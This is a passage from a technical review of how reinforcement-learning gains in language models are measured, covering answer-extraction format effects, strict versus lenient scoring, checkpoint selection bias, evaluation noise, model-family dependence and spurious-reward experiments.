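Lyu generated responses from publicly released models and scored them with extractors copied from public evaluation and training code. The reported gain here is the gain under one of these extractors. Lyu then scored the same responses with a "fixed extractor", which applies one set of rules to both models and accepts answers inside or outside a box. Two quantities follow:

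**format gain D = reported gain − gain under the fixed extractor**

**format share = D / reported gain**

The question about the runner's speed comes from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. On 500 of its questions, the gain was 30.6 points with a box-only extractor and 9.8 with the fixed one. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8/30.6, or 68%. The share exceeds 100% when a gain becomes a loss with the fixed extractor. In one comparison on MMLU-Pro, a reported gain of 25.2 points became a loss of 1.6, so the format gain was 26.8 points and the share was 106%.

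For multiple-choice questions, the fixed extractor first looks for a letter in a box, then for one after "answer is" or "Answer:", then for a letter alone on a line, and finally for one after "option" or "choice". If it finds none, the response counts as wrong. Dropping such responses could raise a model's score by excluding hard questions.

The format gain is only as accurate as the fixed extractor, which missed more of the starting model's answers on ARC-Challenge. The table shows the gain under different extractors for the same two models and 500 questions.

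| Extractor | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's simple-evals: an "Answer:" line | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math: a box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | +9.8 |
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero: the last box | +30.6 |

The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the starting model's responses and 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct answer, usually an option written out on its own line. The starting model therefore scored 87.0% with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, compared with 78.4% with the fixed one. When language models read the responses to 80 of these questions, the starting and trained models both scored 90.0%. The true improvement was probably much smaller than 9.8 points, so the format share of 68% is too low for this case.

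The loss under simple-evals has a different cause. That extractor needs an "Answer:" line. The simple-evals prompt includes an instruction to write one, but Lyu's prompts did not, and the trained model usually put its answer in a box instead.

Such disagreements were common. Lyu compared the largest and smallest gains across extractors for each of 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt. The median difference was 15 points, or 10 without the two simple-evals extractors. Some gains also changed sign depending on the extractor. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, with a prompt that asked for a box, the same responses gave a gain of +31.8 points under a box-only extractor, +3.8 under the fixed extractor and −12.2 under the Qwen2.5-Math extractor.

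### How much of the gain was format

Lyu's main result uses trained models from two related public releases, SimpleRL-Zoo and SimpleRL-Zero. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, without instruction tuning first. Two of the four pairs start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-7B. Each model answered 500 questions from each of MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, under one prompt that specified a boxed letter as the answer format and another that specified no format.

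A format share means little when the gain is close to zero, so Lyu kept only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain. The fixed extractor also had to read at least half of each model's responses, and at similar rates for the two models. This left 46 comparisons, each a combination of model pair, benchmark, prompt and public extractor. The average gain was 22.5 points under the public extractors and 4.0 under the fixed one, which gives a format share of 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%). The interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for differences between model pairs. Including every readable comparison with a non-zero reported gain, positive or negative, lowered the share to 75%.

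To check the fixed extractor, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses and a third settle their disagreements. The readers saw the question, the options and one response, but not the answer key or which model wrote the response. When the fixed extractor had found an answer, the readers found the same one 98.6% of the time. In about a tenth of all the responses, they found an answer where the fixed extractor had found none, and these extra answers were more often correct for the trained models. Using the readers instead of the fixed extractor gave a format share of 77%, but the sample was too small to show whether this differs from 82%. All three readers were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so they may share some errors, and no person has checked the responses.

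The format gain came from a change in where the models put their answers. Among responses with an answer that the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of those from the starting models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of those from the trained models. The starting models usually gave the answer in a sentence. The difference remained when Lyu looked only at questions on which neither model had reached the length limit (34.7% and 81.9%), so it is not explained by responses that were cut off before reaching a box.

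The format share fits this explanation. It was 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and 86% when it did not, because the request led the starting models to box more of their answers. It was about 84% for the two extractors that read only boxed answers, but 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text.

### Cases with little or no format gain

On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the starting and the trained models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that the fixed extractor could read. On these benchmarks, extractors that read only boxed answers measured an average gain of 9.7 points, and the fixed extractor measured 9.6. Extractors that take the last number measured smaller gains than the fixed extractor. One of them, from the training library verl, measured an average gain of 7.3 points where the fixed extractor measured 9.9. Extraction errors can therefore understate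 a gain as well as inflate it.

The result also did not hold for Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with DAPO. The format share for this pair was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before generating the responses, Lyu had stated that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7B and below. The 32B base model boxed its answer in 99.2% of multiple-choice responses when asked to, compared with 42.2% for the smaller base models, so training had little room to improve its formatting.

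However, seven of the nine comparisons behind the 2.1% used the prompt that did not ask for a box. With that prompt, the MATH extractor could extract answers from at most 3% of the base model's responses and 19% of the trained model's. The resulting gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points were close to the fixed extractor's 10.4 to 12.8 points by coincidence, since they came from far fewer answers. The two comparisons that asked for a box are better evidence of a small format gain, as the average gain was 6.4 points under the public extractors and 5.8 under the fixed one. The 32B pair also differs from the others in training method and laboratory, so its result cannot be attributed to model size.

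A different prompt can also reduce the format share. In a pilot study with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, Lyu replaced the model's default system message with a request for a letter in a box. The box-only gain was 18.0 points and the fixed extractor's gain was 12.4, so the format share was 31%. The two main prompts gave shares of 88% and 86% for the same pair and benchmark. The pilot used a different sample of questions and a shorter length limit, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

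The pilot also shows that a gain under the fixed extractor is not necessarily a gain in knowledge or reasoning. The starting model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses, and the trained model in 24%. Of the answers the extractor could read, 55.8% were correct for the starting model and 56.7% for the trained model. Most of the 12.4-point gain therefore came from giving readable answers more often.

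The main result also rests largely on one model family, because the three Qwen pairs account for 98.5% of the total reported gain. In a pilot with 100 questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score appeared to fall 19 points after training under the fixed extractor, but it was unchanged under the MATH extractor and rose 5 points under Open-Reasoner-Zero's. The fixed extractor extracted answers from 80 of the starting model's responses but only 53 of the trained model's. Accuracy on those responses was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after. The apparent loss therefore came from failed extraction, and a fixed extractor that works for Qwen may fail for another family.

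Finally, Lyu did not split any published gain into format and other parts. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU, but its evaluation used a different prompt, random sampling and a script based on Qwen2.5-Math's code, which can read letters outside a box. So we can't conclude that 82% of those 18.6 points were format gain. Many published results could still contain the same kind of error. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the training domain, at least 13 of which came from answers extracted from generated text.

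### Strict and lenient scores during training

Studies that run their own training can track format and correctness separately. A strict score counts a correct answer only if it is in the required format, while a lenient score also counts one given outside that format. The strict gain minus the lenient gain is a format gain as Lyu defines it, with the lenient extractor as the fixed extractor.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained four instruction-tuned models with GRPO on GSM8K. The required format was four hash marks followed by the answer. Their lenient extractor took the answer after the hash marks if there was one, and otherwise took the last number in the response.

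| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1 | 75.4 | +64.3 | +4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 10.2 | 41.5 | +31.3 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7 | 91.6 | +13.9 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 65.6 | 85.4 | +19.8 | +4.1 |

These are large format gains on the kind of mathematics the models trained on, where Lyu found almost none. The difference probably comes from the format, since Qwen models already box their answers to such questions but use hash marks less reliably. Chang and colleagues tested this by changing both the requested and the rewarded format from hash marks to boxes. Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict gain fell from 69.1 points to 6.9. For SmolLM2, which used neither format reliably before training, the gain was about 30 points with either. Format gains thus seem to depend less on the subject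 than on whether the starting model already uses the rewarded format.

Because a lenient extractor can also make mistakes, Chang and colleagues had people judge the final answers in 625 responses from three of their experiments. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the estimated gain from these judgments was between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how one counts unclear answers. The sampling interval ran from −27 to +30 points, so the human judgments do not establish that the model improved. They do show that most of the 64.3-point gain under strict extraction was not an improvement in the answers, because the difference between the strict and human-judged gains was at least 34 points even at the lower end of the interval for that difference.

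Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar pattern on a benchmark the model had not trained on. They rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for correct answers inside tags or a box. After training on GSM8K, its strict score rose by 23 points on GSM8K and 13 on MATH-500, while its lenient score rose by only 5 and 3. Most of the strict-score gain on MATH-500, the harder benchmark, therefore came from learning the answer format.

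In these experiments, the strict score was roughly the lenient score multiplied by the share of responses in the required format. A model with a lenient score of 30% that uses the format in 10% of its responses would have a strict score of about 3%. If it learned to use the format every time, its strict score would reach 30% without any new correct answers.

Longer training also improved the answers. Du and colleagues continued a run for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. The lenient score rose from 30.0% for the original model to 40.8%, the strict score from 5.0% to 40.8%, and the share of responses in the required format from 10.8% to 98.3%. The size of the lenient gain is uncertain, because the intervals for lenient scores in a related test were about 16 points wide. The format changed first. About 86% of the total strengthening of the model's internal features, most of it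 in formatting features, took place in the first 50 steps. A short run can therefore produce a large strict gain before the answers have improved much.

Even when a starting model usually follows the answer format, the problems where it doesn't can account for the entire gain from training. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) divided 4,499 MATH problems by whether the base model had boxed its answer. On the 3,831 problems where it had, training lowered the overall score by 0.24 points under both strict and lenient scoring. The other 668 problems added 2.75 points under strict scoring and 1.49 under lenient scoring. The total gain was therefore about 2.5 points under strict scoring and 1.25 under lenient scoring, so about half of the strict gain came from formatting.

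### When following the format counts as an improvement

One reply to these findings is that a model should follow formatting instructions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts a failed extraction as a wrong answer on these grounds, because the failure partly reflects how well the model follows instructions. A correct answer outside the box is useless to someone whose software reads only boxes. If the trained model boxes more of its answers, it works better with that software, and the strict gain properly measures this improvement.

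This reply supports a claim about usefulness under a particular format, but not the claim that training on mathematics made a model better at science questions, if the starting model already gave the same answers in plain text. A better extractor would recover those answers without any training, and Chang and colleagues found that a clearer prompt could also produce much of the gain. Rewording the request for hash marks raised the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%.

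The reply also holds only if someone asked for the format. In Lyu's study, the format share was highest under the prompt that did not itself request a box. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B used more boxes under that prompt because of habits from training, not because of an instruction. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a partial exception, because its default system message asks for a box. An increase in the number of responses that give any answer, as in the MMLU pilot, is easier to defend as an improvement, since a response without an answer is of little use.

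Training can make a model better at using one answer format but worse at following a request for another, so a higher rate of boxed answers does not show that the model has become better at following instructions in general. Chang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to put its answer after hash marks, both before and after training it to use boxes. Before training, 95.5% of its responses did so. In four of five training runs, this rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and nearly all of the responses without hash marks used a box instead. The same four runs also got worse under two rewordings of the request. In the fifth run, the rate rose by 2.5 points.

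This conflict was almost absent in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct after training with either JSON or XML, data formats it already followed more than 97% of the time when asked. A response can also use the right format but report the wrong answer. When a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on hash marks answered MATH-500 questions, 67 of its 500 responses had the correct value in a box but a wrong value after the hash marks. One response reached −50 and then reported 50. A claim of better instruction following therefore needs tests with several requested formats, including some that the training did not reward, and a check that the value in the requested place is the one the model reached.

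## Which checkpoint is trained and which is reported

Even with a suitable prompt and a careful extractor, researchers must decide which two checkpoints to compare. They choose a starting model before training and then choose which of the run's saved checkpoints to report, sometimes from dozens. People call both decisions "checkpoint selection", but the two affect the reported gain differently. The starting model limits how much training can add. Choosing the reported checkpoint by its test score can produce a gain even if training added nothing.

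### The starting model and the size of the gain

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published models under one protocol, with ten random seeds on AIME and AMC and three on MATH-500. Changing the seed changes which responses a model samples but not its weights. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations across seeds for three starting models and some of the models that other teams trained from them. R1-Distill-1.5B is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1.

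| Starting model | Version tested | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Starting model | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 56.2 ± 5.7 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
| | SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 ± 1.8 | 62.2 ± 3.6 | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 3.4 |
| | LIMR | 76.5 ± 0.4 | 62.2 ± 3.4 | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 |
| | Oat-Zero | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 66.2 ± 3.6 | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 |
| | Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 82.9 ± 0.1 | 67.0 ± 3.9 | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 10.7 ± 3.8 |
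| Qwen2.5-7B | Starting model | 64.6 ± 1.0 | 30.0 ± 9.0 | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| | SimpleRL-Zoo | 77.9 ± 0.8 | 58.0 ± 1.6 | 14.0 ± 2.1 | 4.3 ± 2.7 |
| | Open Reasoner Zero | 83.9 ± 1.1 | 59.5 ± 4.5 | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 |
| | Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 77.1 ± 1.2 | 52.8 ± 4.8 | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Starting model | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
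| | Open-RS3 | 84.2 ± 1.1 | 69.2 ± 5.5 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| | STILL-3 | 86.6 ± 1.9 | 72.5 ± 5.4 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| | FastCuRL | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 78.8 ± 4.1 | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| | DeepScaleR | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 76.2 ± 4.6 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised MATH-500 scores by 12 to 19 points when training started from the two base models, but by at most 3 points when it started from R1-Distill-1.5B. This is partly because R1-Distill-1.5B already scored 84.9% and had little room to improve. But several versions trained from it also gained little on AIME 2024, where it had much more room, starting at 28.7%. Of the models trained from it, Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust, significant improvements across benchmarks only for DeepScaleR. Similarly, Light-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning from the larger R1-Distill-7B, scored within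 2 points of that model on all six benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so a model that imitates its solutions may already have learned much of what it would gain from further training.

The size of a gain is therefore a poor way to rank training methods that start from different models. DeepScaleR gained 2.9 points on MATH-500 and Oat-Zero gained 15.1, yet DeepScaleR finished 8 points higher with about a fifth of the parameters.

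Hochlehnert and colleagues also compare models trained with reinforcement learning to the instruction-tuned version of the same base model. They conclude that instruction tuning usually remains superior, but the results in their table are more mixed. Oat-Zero scores 3.5 points below Alibaba's instruction-tuned model on MATH-500 but 12.3 points above it on AIME 2024. Open Reasoner Zero, the exception they name, scores higher than its instruction-tuned counterpart on five benchmarks but lower on Minerva Math, at 31.6% against 34.9%. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Alibaba included a reinforcement-learning stage when training its instruction-tuned mathematics models.

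Starting from an instruction-tuned model leaves less to gain. When Wu and colleagues ran the same RLVR procedure on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on its instruction-tuned version, the instruction-tuned version's gains on MATH-500 were marginal compared with the base model's. Some of that difference comes from the chat template, which lowers only the base model's starting score.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model with OLMo 2's architecture on 50 billion tokens and ran GRPO from checkpoints saved during that run. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. They tested checkpoints with eight solved examples in the prompt before reinforcement learning, the number that worked best, and with none afterward, so poor prompting of the starting checkpoint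 does not explain the rise. In general, checkpoints that scored higher before reinforcement learning also scored higher after it.

On the harder MATH benchmark, the pretraining data affected the gain from reinforcement learning more than the model's size did. A model with four billion parameters, pretrained on the same text, started with a higher score than the small model but did not gain more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the small model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. A study that reports only the size of its starting model therefore omits much of what determines the gain.

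When the reinforcement-learning stage is short, the final ranking can depend almost entirely on the starting checkpoints. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents each train a model and submit a checkpoint, and every submission then goes through the same five-hour reinforcement-learning stage. The models mostly learn the answer format in that stage, so the final score largely reflects the submitted checkpoint. The submissions from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 200 to 250 updates and scored 9% to 11% on AMC. The submission from Claude Opus 5.5 completed only 97 updates but scored 28.6%.

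Some laboratories search for a good starting checkpoint. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes choosing the fine-tuned checkpoint with the highest potential instead of the best average score. Language models judge the answers, so that untidy formatting does not count against a checkpoint. This method makes sense for building a strong model, but gains reported from a checkpoint with a low average score and high potential will look large. Papers should therefore disclose when the starting model was chosen this way.

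### How much a score moves by chance

The standard deviations in the table above are mostly between 2 and 7 points on AIME and AMC, and under 2 on MATH-500. Most are below the range of 5 to 15 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues give in their text. The upper figure is probably the distance between the highest and lowest scores, because if a model's responses to the 30 AIME questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points.

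Repeating an evaluation on the same questions reveals only part of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from sampling different responses to one question, from data noise, which comes from having tested on these questions and not on others like them. The variances add up:

**total variance = prediction variance + data variance**

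R1-Distill-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 shows how large prediction noise and data noise can be. With one response per question, the total standard error of a score of 28.7% is √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.3 points. The standard deviation across seeds, 4.8 points, estimates the prediction noise. The data noise is then √(8.3² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the prediction noise to 1.5 points but doesn't change the data noise, so the total falls only to 6.9 points.

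A gain is less uncertain than this suggests, because the starting and trained models answer the same questions, and a hard question tends to lower both scores. Wang therefore recommends paired comparison, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question before estimating the error. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if each model answers once and the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing the results and averaging many responses per question reduces that to between 2 and 4 points. On MATH-500, the data noise left after pairing is typically less than half the prediction noise, so collecting extra responses per question is worthwhile there.

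STILL-3 shows why both kinds of noise matter. On AIME 2024, it scored 6.0 points above its starting model. With ten runs of each, prediction noise gives this difference a standard error of about 2.3 points, so lucky sampling probably doesn't explain all of it. On AIME 2025, the difference was 1.7 points, with a standard error of 2.6. A gain on one set of 30 questions can hold up however many seeds are run and still be hard to detect on another set. Similarly, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on small-budget reinforcement learning, recalls being surprised when a ranking based on 36 test samples changed after the test grew to 500.

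### Publishing the best of many scores

Suppose that a training run has no effect at all on R1-Distill-1.5B. The researchers save ten checkpoints, evaluate each once on AIME 2024, and publish the highest score. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected published score is

28.7 + 1.54 × 4.8 = 36.1

The apparent gain is 7.4 points, although the model has not changed. DeepScaleR, the best trained version in the table above, averaged 37.0% over ten seeds. A single published 36% could therefore come from a model almost as good as DeepScaleR or from the best of ten evaluations of the starting model. The more often researchers evaluate, the larger the effect:

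| Evaluations of the unchanged model | Expected highest score | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 32.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 36.1 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 37.7 | 9.0 |

These figures assume that the scores are independent and roughly normal. Neighbouring checkpoints can give similar responses, particularly if the evaluation always takes the most probable token, and correlated scores make the apparent gain smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, the apparent gain from ten evaluations falls from 7.4 to about 5.2 points. Averaging 16 responses per question instead cuts the standard deviation to 1.2 points and the apparent gain to about 1.8. In a real run the checkpoints also differ in ability, so the highest score reflects both skill and luck.

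Reporting the best of ten runs for the starting model too would not fully solve the problem, because DeepScaleR's scores vary more than R1-Distill-1.5B's. The expected best of ten runs is 36.1% for R1-Distill-1.5B and about 47.2% for DeepScaleR. That gap of about 11 points is larger than the 8.3-point gap between their means.

Repeating the evaluation of the chosen checkpoint with new seeds removes the luck in sampling, but not the advantage of having chosen a checkpoint that happens to suit these particular questions. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this advantage in 75 runs that trained models to imitate written solutions and answers. They split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint that scored highest on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint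 beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points on the other. The models always gave their most probable answer, so none of the 1.33 points came from random sampling. The effect might be larger or smaller in reinforcement learning.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives comparable figures for RLVR. Its main experiments consist of 24 runs, comparing four ways of branching a model's solutions during training on three models, in both mathematics and programming. The researchers tested each run on the benchmarks every 20 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average. They then rescored all the runs under two other rules. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark gave scores 0.5 points higher on average than those reported. Scores chosen this way were also higher than scores at a fixed step common to each group of runs,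 by 2.0 points for the existing methods and 1.7 for the new ones. Some of this gain may be real, since a model can peak and then get worse.

The choice of rule helped the existing methods slightly more, so it did not create the paper's main result. The new methods kept their lead in mathematics on all three models under every rule, but closer rankings changed. On OLMo-3-7B, the two new methods scored 23.3% and 22.2% at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2% at the common step. On Qwen3-4B's programming tests, the method that ranked first of four at the best checkpoint did not rank first at the common step. An improvement of a point or less can therefore depend on the selection rule, which the paper notes most RLVR papers do not specify.

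Choosing checkpoints or settings by their AIME 2024 scores could also explain why some models improve on AIME 2024 but barely or not at all on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that LIMR scored 10.0 points above its starting model on the 2024 test and 0.9 points below it on the 2025 test. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on the 2024 test and 0.1 on the 2025 test. The same gap would appear if the starting models had memorized the 2024 questions, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the scores alone.

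### Choosing a checkpoint without the test questions

The usual remedy is a validation set, a separate group of questions that researchers use only for making choices. *AIPO* (2026) holds out part of the training data, scores every method on it every 10 steps for 200 steps, and reports the test results of each method's best-scoring checkpoint, including the baselines', so no method gets more chances than another. *PragReST* (2026), a study of how models interpret implied meaning, generates a new set of questions for this purpose and discards any that also appear in the training data.

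Choosing a checkpoint on a validation set prevents bias but does not guarantee a better checkpoint. For 60 of the mathematical runs they studied, Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on about 310 validation examples and tested them on new questions. The chosen checkpoints scored 0.01 points higher than the final ones, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. Checkpoints chosen by validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts the written solutions, scored 0.70 points below the final ones.

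Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, compared rules for choosing a checkpoint after reinforcement learning. They trained three models of up to one billion parameters, with three training seeds and ten saved checkpoints per run. These are the MATH-500 scores after training on GSM8K. The last rule, which the team proposes, uses the training reward on the questions where the model was least certain.

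| Selection rule | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Falcon3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest training reward | 19.7 | 75.4 | 18.5 |
| Highest validation reward | 21.5 | 75.4 | 18.2 |
| Last checkpoint | 21.0 | 75.1 | 17.5 |
| Reward on uncertain questions | 20.3 | 75.4 | 20.2 |

In this table, Nguyen and colleagues' rule is clearly ahead only for Falcon3-1B, and for Qwen2.5-0.5B it does worse than keeping the last checkpoint. They nevertheless conclude that it consistently finds stronger checkpoints. The training reward is the easiest guide to obtain but can mislead badly. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

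Reporting the last checkpoint of a run whose length was fixed in advance seems to have few drawbacks, and it removes the choice of checkpoint. When a paper has selected checkpoints on its benchmarks, readers can also compare the selected scores with the last-checkpoint scores to see whether selection changed the results. *DyJR* (2026) had no validation set and acknowledges that choosing checkpoints on the benchmarks can bias results upward. It evaluated at steps 80, 160 and 240, and in every run of its repeated comparison the highest average came at step 240, so reporting the last checkpoint would have given the same scores.

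The last checkpoint can still score low by chance. *Signal and Noise* (2025) smooths out fluctuation between checkpoints by averaging the scores of the final few. When Wang averaged results over five consecutive checkpoints in a comparison of two training runs on 500 software-repair tasks, the difference between the runs rose from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Publishing the whole training curve also lets readers see whether the reported score lies on a plateau or an isolated peak. However, the curve cannot show data noise, because every point on it comes from the same questions.

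### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

All the methods so far apply to checkpoints that already exist, but training also involves chance. The training seed affects the order of the questions and the responses the model learns from, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end with different weights. Evaluating one trained model a hundred times gives a precise score for that model, but we can't tell from that score how another run of the recipe would do.

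*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter when a difference is small. It compares GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with three training seeds for each method and 256 sampled responses per AIME question. The table gives pass@1.

| Training seed | GRPO | Cue-GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | −0.1 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | +1.0 |
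| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | −0.5 |

In the main experiment, which used seed 42, the variant scored one point higher on pass@1, but its average advantage over the three seeds was 0.1 points. Its advantage was larger with 256 attempts per question, and it held for all three seeds.

Some rankings hold across training seeds. *DAGent* (2026), a study of research agents built on Qwen3-8B, trained each reinforcement-learning variant with three seeds. The standard deviations for its own agent were below 1.6 points on all three benchmarks, and no seed reversed the order of the two training algorithms it compared.

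Reinforcement learning can be far less stable when it starts from an early checkpoint. Bansal and colleagues found that between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, it failed to improve the model with some training seeds, though this problem had disappeared by 10 billion. They report results from the seeds that worked. At 4 billion tokens, a successful and an unsuccessful run had nearly identical training rewards, so the training reward did not reveal the failure. The unsuccessful run's validation reward reached only 10%, all of it for format. The reported rise from 2% to 18% on GSM8K therefore shows that reinforcement learning can work from such an early checkpoint, but it overstates what an average run would achieve.

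The number of training runs a study needs depends on how much the runs vary. By a standard rule of thumb, a study needs about 16*s*²/*d*² runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points, where *s* is the standard deviation across runs. If *s* is 1.6 points, the upper limit in *DAGent*, detecting a 2-point difference takes about ten runs per method. If *s* is 5 points, it takes 100. Three seeds, the usual number in these studies, are enough to expose an unstable ranking but seldom establish a small improvement.

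## Model family: the same training with different results

Repeating a training run with new seeds shows how reliably a method improves one model, but not whether it would improve a model with different pretraining. In mathematics, the same training can raise one model's score by more than 20 points and leave another's unchanged or reduce it.

### What makes two families independent

Two model families are independent tests of a training method when they do not share the features of pretraining that could make the method work. If a method succeeds on Qwen2.5-7B, it may be a good method in general, or it may depend on something in Alibaba's pretraining text. Success on Qwen2.5-14B does little to separate these explanations, because we would expect it under both. Success on Llama is more informative, because we would clearly expect it only if the method is good in general.

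Models of different sizes can gain similar abilities from training on the same text. Tu and colleagues gave models fragments of MATH-500 questions and tested how many questions they could complete. In the easiest version of the test, five Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters completed 45% to 60% of the questions, while a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters completed 3%.

A simple formula shows how little extra sizes may add. Suppose a study averages the gains on n models, and the gains on any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The average is then worth as much as an average over

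n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. If ρ is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, four Qwen models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of sizes is ever worth more than 1.25.

Testing several sizes is still the way to find out whether a result depends on size. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared methods of choosing and weighting training questions. One selection method scored 0.8 points below uniform sampling on Qwen2.5-3B, but 0.1 points above it on the 7B model and 1.2 points above on the 14B model. The 3B and 14B results each come from three training seeds, so the change of sign may be due to chance.

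Models listed under different family names are not always independent. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B under a separate "DeepSeek" family, although Alibaba pretrained it. A study that tests it alongside Qwen2.5-Math-7B covers only one family, though the two models have different training histories.

Successive generations from one developer can also differ more than models from rival companies. *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute, 2025) reports MATH scores of 30.1% for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, 87.3% for Olmo 3 7B Instruct and 82.3% for Qwen3 8B. Olmo 3 Instruct learned partly from Qwen's output, although the Allen Institute pretrained it separately. According to the same report, one stage of its training used pairs of good and bad responses, with many of the good ones taken from Qwen3 32B and the bad ones from Qwen3 0.6B.

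### Training on true, wrong and random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on model families. The researchers, who created the filler-text prompt, replaced the usual reward for correct answers with less and less informative ones and trained ten models with each. They released the paper in June 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

Every run used GRPO and questions from the DeepScaleR training dataset. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 questions, and these 1,024 responses were used for eight updates. The main runs lasted 300 steps. The table shows the five rewards and how much each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score, which was 49.4% before training.

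| Reward | A response earns 1 if … | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | its answer matches the key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers that the untrained model gave | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | its answer matches a most common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a simulated coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format only | it contains a box with anything inside | 13.8 |

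For the wrong-label run, Shao and colleagues kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was incorrect, and then rewarded that answer. This produced 83% of the gain from true labels, and rewarding responses by coin flip produced 74%. Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 led to similar gains at different speeds. With a probability of zero, all rewards were equal and the score did not change.

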